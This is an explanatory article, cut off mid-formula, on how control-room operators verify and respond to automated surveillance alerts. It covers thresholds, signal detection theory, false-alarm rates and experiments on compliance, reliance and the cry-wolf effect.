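# How human operators respond to automated surveillance alerts

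## How an automated surveillance alert is made and handled

An automated surveillance alert, also called an alarm, is a message from detection software that something may need a person's attention. The software continuously examines data, most often video from security cameras, and sends an alert when a measurement passes a preset level. Some systems look for people in closed areas or for overly dense crowds. Others compare faces with a list or search images for guns. An operator, usually in a control room, receives the alert and decides what to do with it. If the operator asks for help at the scene, a police officer or security guard goes there.

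A French law of May 2023, passed ahead of the Paris Olympics, let police and transport companies run detection software on live security video at large events, as an experiment lasting until March 2025. The evaluation committee's detailed report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), describes who received the alerts and what those people could do with them.

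### Why control rooms use alerts

The simplest reason for using automated alerts is that operators have too many cameras to watch. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and a few dozen video operators. If fifty operators were on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras.

Other control rooms are less extreme, but their operators still have far more cameras than one person can watch. *See no evil* (Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, 2017), a review of the psychology of surveillance work, cites a control room study in which a single operator could be responsible for up to 175 cameras. In laboratory experiments, performance declines when people monitor just four scenes at once. Most of the literature on camera control rooms reviewed in *Human Factors of CCTV* sets a maximum of 16 live images per operator, and some research finds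 a substantially lower chance of detecting an incident above 100 cameras. The same review warns that there are too few field experiments to generalise from.

Attention also fades with time. In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines. Mackworth simulated the job in a laboratory by having observers watch a clock hand move in regular steps over a plain white background and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly afterwards. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but critical events.

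The cause of the vigilance decrement is still in dispute after 75 years. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) sets out three possibilities: observers may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, grow more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. An alert that directs an operator to the right screen helps much more if the operator has looked away than if they see the event but hesitate to report it. Mackworth's results fit the idea that attention lapses. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, while urging people to be attentive had no effect.

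It is uncertain how well the clock predicts the behaviour of professionals. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of declining vigilance in a medical database, only four of them from real workplaces. One of the four, on radar operators, found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes. Another mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. However, *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which trained lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes of continuous watching. ADABTS's *Final Report Summary*, from a European Union project on detecting abnormal behaviour in crowds, says "video blindness" often sets in after 40 minutes, a figure best read as a rule of thumb. Operators do tire of watching, but nobody can say with confidence how soon.

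Long shifts, rare incidents and other duties make steady watching even harder. Hodgetts and colleagues report a shift pattern of four 12-hour days, a two-day break and four 12-hour nights. On one British college campus, operators monitored 11 cameras around the clock for three weeks without finding an incident, and relieved the monotony with newspapers and crosswords. People searching images also miss rare targets more often than common ones. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, cite an estimate of one critical incident every four days for an operator in a local police station. They did their fieldwork at Quebec City's airport, where operators watch a wall of 60 camera images while also answering calls from the field, writing security reports and helping to manage passenger arrivals.

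An alert replaces this open-ended search with the narrower task of checking whether a specific event is happening on a specific camera now. The number of cameras is a stronger reason for using alerts than the decline in operators' vigilance over time, because even a perfectly attentive operator cannot watch 1,400 images at once.

### From camera to patrol

Technicians and managers decide in advance what can trigger an alert. For each camera, they draw a detection zone on the image, select the events to look for, and set a threshold, the score or level above which the detector raises an alert. For crowd density, French services often chose more than five people per square metre, with more than ten people present. They could also restrict detection to certain hours and set a minimum delay between two alerts of the same kind from the same camera. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, cut that delay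 to 30 seconds for fear of missing something important. Any of these settings can prevent an alert, and the operator on shift controls none of them. In the French experiment, operators had to ask an administrator even to pause detection on a camera that kept sending useless alerts.

On the day, the camera sends its video to a server, where the software estimates how many people are in the zone and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the software raises no alert, and no one learns that it made this decision. This is the only step at which the software can end the process without a person.

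When a detection exceeds the threshold, a short message appears on the operator's screen giving the camera, date, time and type of event. The French systems added nothing else and did not outline the part of the picture that had set off the alert. RATP would have liked an outline, while SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without being influenced by the software. Other designs send more, such as the system described in *Beyond the Interface* (2026), which cuts a 5-to-10-second clip around the suspected event and notifies users so that they can watch it.

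The operator then verifies the alert by checking it against the image or another source before anyone acts. SNCF's operators could call up any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, most of which had no detection software, to see the same spot from another angle. RATP's staff did the same with neighbouring cameras and worked in pairs when in doubt. An operator who finds nothing wrong dismisses the alert.

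The person who checks an alert may not be the one who decides whether to send a team. The RATP staff who watched for alerts sat in a separate room, mainly because the company's security control post had no space for extra screens. When they thought an alert was credible, they contacted the control post with the type of event and the camera, and the control post decided whether to send a team. Either the staff or the control post could therefore stop an alert. At SNCF, the video operator who verified an alert could call for a railway security team. In Cannes, the people watching for alerts were municipal police officers.

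The officer who arrives at the scene is the last person who can end the response, by finding that no action is needed. When SNCF's software detected someone in a tunnel closed to the public, the operator saw the trespass live and called a security team, which issued a citation. The offence report names the operator but doesn't mention the algorithm, because a human was considered to have made the detection, so the alert can't be traced from offence reports alone.

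A log of each alert remains after it has been handled. French law required the software to record every alert automatically, and SNCF could trace which operator had acknowledged each one. Some systems also use their records to update the detector. Users of the design in *Beyond the Interface* label each clip, and validated labels go back into the software to reduce later false alarms. The French government ruled out this kind of learning, so operators' conclusions about alerts did not change its detectors.

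Both arrangements are called "human in the loop", which causes some confusion. *Beyond the Interface* uses the term for feedback, in which people teach the detector. In law and in debates about policing, it usually means that a person must judge an alert before it has any consequences. Under the French statute, for example, the software may only draw attention to an event, and no individual decision or prosecution may rest on its output alone. A system can have this safeguard without the feedback, as the French systems did. The claim that people correct the machine's mistakes concerns the safeguard.

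### What an alert claims

Verification can take a second or prove impossible, depending on what the alert asserts.

| Claim | Example | What the operator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A rule was broken | Person in a closed area | Is someone inside the line, and do they have permission? |
| An object is present | Gun, abandoned bag | What is it, and does it have an owner nearby? |
| A face matches a list | Wanted person at a station gate | Do two images show the same person? |
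| A state was reached | Crowd too dense | How many people are in this space? |
| Behaviour is unusual | Crowd suddenly scattering | Does this movement depart from what is normal here, and does it matter? |
| An event may follow | Warning of a possible crush | Is something going to happen? |

An alert about someone entering a closed area is the easiest to check. The boundary is known, and an operator can usually tell at a glance whether someone has crossed it, although a flat image can make a passenger on the platform edge seem to stand over the track. Finding out whether the person is allowed to be there can take longer.

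What an operator needs to check an alert depends on what the system detected. In Cannes the gun detector reacted to outstretched arms, bag straps and pushchairs, which a person can recognise at once. It also reacted to an imitation gun won at a fairground stall, which an operator may not be able to tell from a real one by the picture alone. For an unattended bag, the operator often needs to see beyond the frame, because the owner may be standing just outside the camera's view. For a face match, which the French law excluded, the operator has to compare two images of a stranger, and another view of the same station helps little unless it shows the face better.

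Density, measured in people per square metre, is hard to judge by eye from a high camera, and the service sets its own threshold between busy and too dense.

No fixed line marks where behaviour becomes unusual. The ADABTS researchers treated much public behaviour as a sequence of basic activities, such as entering, queuing, waiting and leaving. Software learns the usual sequences and flags a transition that does not fit. Such an alert means that something is rare in that place, and the operator has to judge whether it is dangerous. As a crowd becomes denser, the software can no longer follow individuals and has to use cruder measures of motion, so its alerts become less precise when the crowd is most worrying. The project's test recordings used at most 30 actors in the entrance hall of a football stadium, which is far less crowded than a packed concourse. SNCF, working with real passengers,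 found it hard to define a rapid gathering or dispersal in a way that excluded a group of people merely walking in the same direction.

An anticipatory alert warns of a possible event before any event can be verified. It is the hardest kind of alert to check because the operator would see a calm picture whether the warning was wrong or correct but early.

### Four outcomes

In the station entrance example, the threshold is five people per square metre. An alert is a hit if the crowd is that dense and a false alarm if the entrance is half empty. If the crowd is that dense but no alert arrives, perhaps because the software has trouble counting bodies pressed close together, the result is a miss. If the entrance is half empty and no alert arrives, the result is a correct silence.

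Some alerts are technically correct but have no practical use. For example, the software may correctly detect a dense crowd, but nobody needs to act because the people are queuing for a concert and a dozen stewards are already watching them. The Comité d'évaluation treats such cases as operational false positives, and its examples include maintenance staff in closed areas. Whether a service counts these alerts as hits or false alarms can change its published accuracy considerably.

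Hits and false alarms appear on the operator's screen and in the log, but misses and correct non-alerts do not. To count misses, someone has to watch the same video independently, or stage events and check whether the software raises an alert. The French services rarely did either, citing a lack of time and staff. Lowering the alert threshold would turn some misses into hits but also produce more false alarms.

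Because of the same asymmetry, an operator who verifies alerts can reject false alarms but cannot catch events the system missed, unless the operator or someone at the station happens to be watching anyway.

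## Alert thresholds and the share of alerts that are true

Changing a detector's threshold affects how many alerts operators receive, how many of those are true and how many real events trigger no alert. Signal detection theory is the usual tool for working out these effects. According to *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000), engineers developed it to measure how well electronic receivers picked out faint radio signals from noise, and psychologists were applying it to human perception by 1954. The same mathematics describes a detector, a person or the two working together.

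### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a gun detector scores every minute of video from every camera. Most minutes with a gun score high and most without one score low, but a half-hidden gun may score low, and a bag strap or an umbrella sometimes scores high. On a graph, the two sets of scores form overlapping bell-shaped curves. A score in the overlap could come from a minute with or without a gun, and no amount of tuning will show which.

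The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, treats a d′ of 5 as near-perfect.

In the theory, the threshold is called the criterion, and β measures how strict it is. β is how many times more likely a score exactly at the threshold is when the event is present than when it is absent. A detector with a high β raises an alert only on strong evidence.

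Anyone who knows two rates can calculate d′. The hit rate is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful intervals that do. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a d′ of 1.64 + 2.33, or about 4.

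If the service raises the alert threshold until only 0.1% of uneventful intervals cause an alert, the same detector finds 81% of events instead of 95%. If the service lowers it until the detector finds 99% of events, the false-alarm rate rises to 5%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates for every threshold, and changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the service needs a detector with a higher curve. For example, one with a d′ of 5 would find 97% of events at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a supplier cuts false alarms by adjusting the settings, the detector will therefore miss more events unless the detector itself has improved.

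These figures assume bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not follow those curves far from the peaks, so the calculations below show only the direction and rough size of each effect, not how any particular product will perform.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A hit rate of 95% is the chance of an alert given an event. The operator needs to know the reverse, the chance of an event given an alert, which is the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule connects the two. An alert can arise in two ways: an event happens and the detector catches it, or nothing happens and the detector reacts anyway. The positive predictive value is the first as a share of both:

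positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

A control room with 100 cameras, each analyzed in one-minute intervals, covers 100,000 intervals in about 17 hours. If one interval in 100,000 contains a real incident, a detector that flags 95% of intervals with incidents and 1% of those without will produce, on average, 0.95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones in that time, or one false alert every minute. About one alert in 1,050 is true.

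Next, an operator checks each alert, accepting 90% of the true ones and mistakenly accepting 5% of the false ones. If the operator's errors are independent of the detector's, 0.855 true alerts and 50 false ones get through, and the positive predictive value rises to about 1.7%. The operator has rejected 950 false alerts, but 59 of every 60 requests for a team are still mistaken. The operator has also dismissed a tenth of the real incidents that the detector found, so the two together catch 85.5% of all real incidents.

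The service could have reached the same final number of false alerts without an operator by raising the threshold, but the detector would then find 75% of incidents. Under these generous assumptions, the human check raises the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

The cause is the low base rate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about warnings in cars. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will be true, even with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. Better engineering helps less than one would hope, since even the detector with a d′ of 5, set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would be wrong in about 103 of every 104 alerts.

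Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The detector in the example is right in 99% of intervals, but one that never raised an alert would be right in 99.999%.

Laboratory experiments can also hide how few alerts are true in practice, because researchers usually make events much more common than they are in life. Schuler's textbook illustration has 40 events in 100 cases, with 32 hits and 24 false alarms, so 57% of alerts are true. If only one case in 100,000 were an event, the same detector would raise about 50,000 alerts for each true one. We may therefore learn little about a control room where almost no alerts are true from an experiment in which people act sensibly on alerts that are right more than half the time.

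Police in London, by contrast, use live face recognition with a very low false-alarm rate. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 33 alerts from roughly 61,000 faces in the first four deployments of the year, at a minimum match score of 0.64. The force classed all 33 as true, though one was unconfirmed. For an earlier period, BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force had ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%.

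The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One in 330,000 is also 0.0003%, so the two forces had the same rate of false alerts per face but opposite results. Few people on the railway force's watchlist may have walked past, or the software may have missed some who did. The alert counts don't show which, and a single alert is little evidence for judging the system.

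### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory has a formula for the best criterion, which Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out for a person working alone. It applies to a detector working alone too:

β* = (P(no event) / P(event)) × (value of correct silence + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)

The first fraction is the odds against an event. In the example they are 99,999 to 1, so an alert is more likely to be wrong than right unless the evidence is extremely strong. The numerator of the second fraction is what the service loses by raising an alert when nothing is happening (the harm of the false alarm plus any gain from staying silent). The denominator is what it loses by staying silent during a real event (the harm of the miss plus the lost benefit of a hit). The worse a miss is compared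 with a false alarm, the lower β* becomes and the more readily the detector should raise an alert.

If a missed incident and a false alert were equally bad, the example detector would find only 18% of incidents at its best threshold. Hardly anyone would install such a system, so services that buy a detector are assuming that misses are far worse. The table shows how much worse they must be for each threshold to be the best choice, as measured by the numerator and denominator of the second fraction.

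| False-alarm rate | Events found | Share of alerts that are true | How many times worse a miss must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1 in 5,050 | 390,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 1 in 1,050 | 26,000 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1 in 124 | 1,200 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 in 18 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 38% | 1 in 3.6 | 12 |

A ratio of 26,000 may be reasonable. If a false alarm takes half a minute of an operator's time, worth perhaps 25 cents, the 1% setting is right when a missed event costs about $6,500. A crowd crush that kills people does far more harm than that. If missing one is a million times worse than a wasted check, the best setting has a false-alarm rate of 8%, and operators would get eight false alerts a minute from 100 cameras.

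The best setting is different when a false alarm sends armed police to a person holding an umbrella. The officers may frighten or injure someone, and they are unavailable elsewhere. Suppose the service judges a missed gun to be 100 times worse than a wrongful armed response. If every alert led straight to a dispatch, the best setting would have a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and miss four guns in ten. Many people will find that unacceptable, but to justify a lower threshold they would have to argue that a wrongful armed response is less than a hundredth as bad as a missed gun, or that someone will stop such responses before they happen.

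The base rate affects β* as much as the stakes do. If a crush is 100 times more likely in the half-hour when a stadium empties than on an ordinary afternoon, β* is 100 times lower during that half-hour. A single threshold for the whole week will be too high at the dangerous moments, too low the rest of the time, or both.

The share of alerts that are true depends on how an event is defined, and for some alerts the threshold is part of the definition. Gorodnichy, Laganiere and Macrini (2014), in *Video analytics evaluation*, define loitering as staying in a scene for more than T seconds, with T depending on the application. Cutting T from ten minutes to two produces more alerts, and each is correct by definition, even if the person is waiting for a friend. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock describe a similar difficulty in air traffic control. US rules define a conflict as two aircraft coming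 within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but a controller may treat eight miles as urgent in busy airspace and be unconcerned by six when the aircraft are in level cruise. They propose treating an event as partly present, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suits crowd density well, since little changes between 4.9 and 5.1 people per square metre.

People are not very good at setting alert thresholds themselves. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which users generally moved the threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and one in which they moved it the wrong way about 30% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker. Which threshold worked better depended on both the person and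 the text. A more sensitive threshold reduced errors by 30% for the more able participants on the easier passages. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold that had worked better for them.

Setting a threshold is harder for a security service than for someone correcting spelling. Meyer and Sheridan point out in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that control over a setting helps only users who have the relevant information. The formula requires the base rate, and finding the setting that matches its answer requires the detector's hit rate at different thresholds. Both depend on counting the events that produced no alert, which the French services rarely did. Without that count, a manager sees false alarms every day but almost never sees misses, and will be tempted to raise the threshold merely because false alarms are more visible.

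### The detector and the operator as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the detector and the operator as a single system in which both watch noisy and partly overlapping information. They showed that the pair does not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which is the one that gives the detector its best balance of hits and false alarms. They also showed that adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

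In the gun example, when every alert led to a dispatch, the best setting found 60% of guns and caused ten wrongful dispatches per 100,000 intervals. With the operator who accepts 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, a false alert leads to a quick check and, one time in 20, a wrongful dispatch, so the service can tolerate many more false alerts. If the burden of checking is negligible, the best false-alarm rate for the detector rises from 0.01% to about 0.14%. The detector then finds 83% of guns, and the detector and operator together catch 75%, with about seven wrongful dispatches instead of ten. Both figures improve even though the detector itself raises many more false alarms.

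Gadala and colleagues take from Sorkin's work the example of a smoke alarm set to react to the faintest trace of smoke. The alarm itself misses almost no fires, but people who hear it every time they make toast may begin to ignore it (the cry-wolf effect). More fires may then go unanswered than with a less sensitive alarm.

How much can a person add at best? Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated this for someone who examines every case and also gets a yes-or-no signal from an aid. The ideal user keeps two criteria, a lenient one for cases with an alert and a strict one for cases without. Assuming that the person and the aid have independent information, the highest combined sensitivity is approximately

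d′ (pair) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(human) × d′(aid))

A person and an automated aid gain most from working together when their abilities are similar. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 1, the pair's computed best is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

Real users fall short of those upper limits. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people adjusted too little to the quality of an aid, giving too much weight to poor aids and too little to good ones. A person who overrules a much better detector can make the pair perform worse than the detector alone. Douer and Meyer conclude that a human in the loop doesn't necessarily contribute meaningfully to the outcome.

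In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport security screeners examine simulated X-ray images with the help of an explosives detector. The detector helped only a little when the screeners were already good at the task, but a detector with a higher d′ helped a lot when they did worse unaided.

In Meyer and Kuchar's model, the user looks at every case, but a control room operator with 100 cameras mostly looks at the ones with alerts and so rarely catches events the detector misses.

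### Is a low threshold safe if a person checks the alerts?

The argument for a low threshold is that misses can be catastrophic, while false alarms take only a moment because an operator will filter them out. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes this as designers' usual reasoning. It is partly right, because a competent check justifies a lower threshold than the detector would need alone, as the gun example showed.

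It is also clear that someone should check alerts before anyone acts on them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule for when a human review is worth its cost. If q is the chance that the machine's output is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of the review and r the chance of an error remaining afterwards, then review pays when

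q < 1 − r − c/L

For an alert with a one-in-1,050 chance of being true, q is about 0.001. Checking it first is worthwhile unless the check is nearly as burdensome as a mistaken dispatch or leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. The same work warns, however, that reviewers' skill varies, that errors can be correlated and that queues cause delay. Each of these is a problem for the low-threshold argument, which goes further than the rule by assuming that the operator's capacity and accuracy stay the same however many alerts the detector sends.

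Wickens and Colcombe's experiments are the best evidence for low thresholds. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an imperfect alert. In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold so that the alert made four false alarms for every miss. Accuracy and tracking performance were both better than with an alert that made equal numbers of each. But roughly half the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, and even the alert prone to false alarms was right 42 times out of 58, or 72% of the time. That result seems unlikely to carry over to a room where one alert in 1,050 is true. Hügli and colleagues found that screeners' compliance depended on the share of alerts that were true, and they advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when that share falls below half.

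If each check takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle two alerts a minute. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, alerts from the 100 cameras fill half the operator's time, and the operator and detector together catch 85.5% of incidents. Lowering the threshold until the detector finds 99% of incidents raises the number of alerts to five a minute, of which the operator can check only two. If the operator chooses those two at random, the operator and detector together catch 36% of incidents, less than half the earlier share.

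The best setting for this operator is a false-alarm rate of about 2%, at which alerts take up all the available time and the pair catches 87.5%. A second operator would allow a rate of 4% but raise the catch to only 89%. In practice, operators reach their limit at a lower rate, because alerts arrive in bunches and operators also have to answer telephones. People under pressure also choose which alerts to skip. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check the output of an AI system while work piles up. As the queue grows, each minute of a reviewer's time becomes more valuable, so the reviewer checks only the items that look riskiest. A low threshold therefore changes how people check as well as how much they have to check.

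The extra alerts can also keep operators from watching other cameras, where the detector may have missed an event. Gadala and colleagues cite a similar problem in mammography, where a study found that more false prompts led readers to miss more possible cancers in the parts of the image without prompts.

**Steady accuracy.** Some models treat the human reviewer as infallible. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, sends uncertain cases to a person who identifies them all correctly. The worked example uses a lower hit rate of 90%, but it still assumes that this rate stays the same when nearly every alert is false.

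*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

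If the same thing happens to the operator in the example, and misses among true alerts rise from 10% to 30% with d′ unchanged, the pair's hit rate falls from 85.5% to 66.5%. False acceptances also fall, from 5% to about 0.8%, so one accepted alert in 13 is true instead of one in 60, and patrols respond to fewer false alerts. The service lowered its threshold to avoid misses, but the operator's additional misses would offset some of that gain.

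The size of the effect in control rooms is uncertain. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may reflect publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, whereas an operator who dismisses a real incident may never find out. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, far above one in 1,050.

Multiplying the detector's rates by the operator's is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that things that fool the detector are no more likely than others to fool the operator. But some objects, such as toy guns, can fool both. If half the false alerts in the example came from such objects and the operator accepted 50% of them, about 275 false alerts would get through instead of 50, and one accepted alert in about 320 would be true. Raising the threshold does not necessarily solve this. *Detection of false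 positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports that stricter settings left fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for people to spot.

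## How false alarms and missed events change operators' responses

An operator's responses to alerts change with experience of the detector. Someone who has checked 200 harmless alerts may take longer to open the next one, and someone who learns that the software missed a fight may start watching that camera directly.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, named these two reactions compliance and reliance. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Meyer's example is a cockpit warning about ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who acts when the warning comes on shows compliance. A pilot who assumes that nothing is wrong while the warning is off, and so takes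 no precautions against ice, shows reliance.

A rational operator's compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, and their reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent intervals in which nothing is happening. Because false alarms reduce the first value and misses reduce the second, Meyer predicts that false alarms will lower only compliance and misses will lower only reliance.

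In the example with 100 cameras, one alert in 1,050 is true, and about one silent interval in two million contains a missed incident. Operators who followed the analysis would doubt nearly every alert and hardly ever worry about a silent camera.

### Experiments with false alarms and misses

The best-known test of the prediction is an experiment with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley described it in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published it in a journal in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 half-minute trials. Some students had no help. The others heard a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the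 researchers told them which kind of error to expect.

| Alert | Errors in 80 trials | Response time when the alert was true | Sensitivity (d′) on the gauge task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.91 s (same trials, unaided) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | None | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect one, and they did worse on the gauge than students with no alert. They still accepted 93% of true alerts, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones. Misses did not harm compliance. Students responded at once when the miss-prone alert sounded, and they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

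Unexpectedly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The false-alarm-prone alert never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. Yet in the seconds before any alert, these students already controlled the joystick worse than those with the perfect alert, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had lowered both compliance and reliance, and were therefore more damaging than misses.

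That conclusion depends on how one measures reliance. An alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds, so students may have been reading the gauge early to be ready for it. The researchers suggest this too, and also that the frequent sounds may have been distracting or the obvious errors may have damaged trust in the whole system. The students' answers fit Meyer's prediction better than their attention did. When the alert was correctly silent, students with the false-alarm-prone version agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the miss-prone version. But the 92% comes from only eight trials per student.

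In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use of an automated aid*, Rice and McCarley (2011) also found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance in a target detection task, while misses lowered only reliance. They suggested that people notice false alarms more easily. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to rule out this explanation in a 2012 experiment, reported in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. They also pointed out that the earlier experiments used aids that made only one type of error, so either every alert or every silence was correct.

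In one experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers after a red signal told them to expect it or a green signal told them not to. Varying the share of green signals that were correct from 75% to 95% did not significantly change compliance with the red ones, but varying the share of correct red signals over the same range did change reliance on the green ones. When 75% of red signals were correct, students gave the green ones no weight, even though 90% of those were correct. Greater visibility of false alarms cannot easily explain this, because both signals were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to trust it when it indicates that nothing is there.

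Other experiments have not found false alarms to be generally worse. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer predicted. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount. Misses reduced reliance more than false alarms did, which was also true of the answers in the Illinois experiment, but false alarms may also have reduced it.

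In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) used a simulated baggage search to try to reproduce the finding that false alarms do more harm than misses. People responded faster to bags with a target when their aid was prone to misses, but the two types of error produced no general difference in speed or accuracy. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, student pilots tracked better but complied less with the alerts. This suggests that they were more willing to look away when the alert rarely missed anything.

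The difficulty of the task may explain some of the disagreement. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that most of the experiments in which false alarms did more harm than misses used difficult detection tasks. An earlier study found that false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust when both were easy to spot.

There is strong evidence that false alarms lower compliance, but little sign that misses do. It is uncertain whether false alarms also make operators less willing to trust the system when it gives no alert. If they do, operators may check cameras without alerts and find something the software missed. But this takes attention from other work, and an operator with 100 cameras has only a small chance of looking at the right one.

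Misses may also affect camera operators less than the experiments suggest. Both Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues told participants after every trial whether they had been right, so participants could learn how often the aid missed something. Control room staff rarely find out about misses, so they could have no reason to rely less on a detector that misses a quarter of all incidents.

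### Why operators stop responding to alerts

After many false alarms, operators often respond to later alerts slowly or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a term associated with the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on false alarms in 1984. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites an experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were true, but clearly slowed down when only 25% were. The term describes a behavior that has several possible causes.

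In probability matching, people respond to about the same proportion of alerts as they expect to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or none.

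Matching the response rate to the share of alerts that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If 75% of alerts are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to discover. Many of those who matched agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once they heard it described, so matching seems to be an intuitive habit that people can override by thinking about the alternative. In a control room where one alert in 1,050 is true, an operator who matched would ignore nearly every alert.

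Ignoring alerts can also be rational. Suppose the operator cannot verify an alert and must either act on it or not. Acting is worthwhile only if

positive predictive value > C / (C + L)

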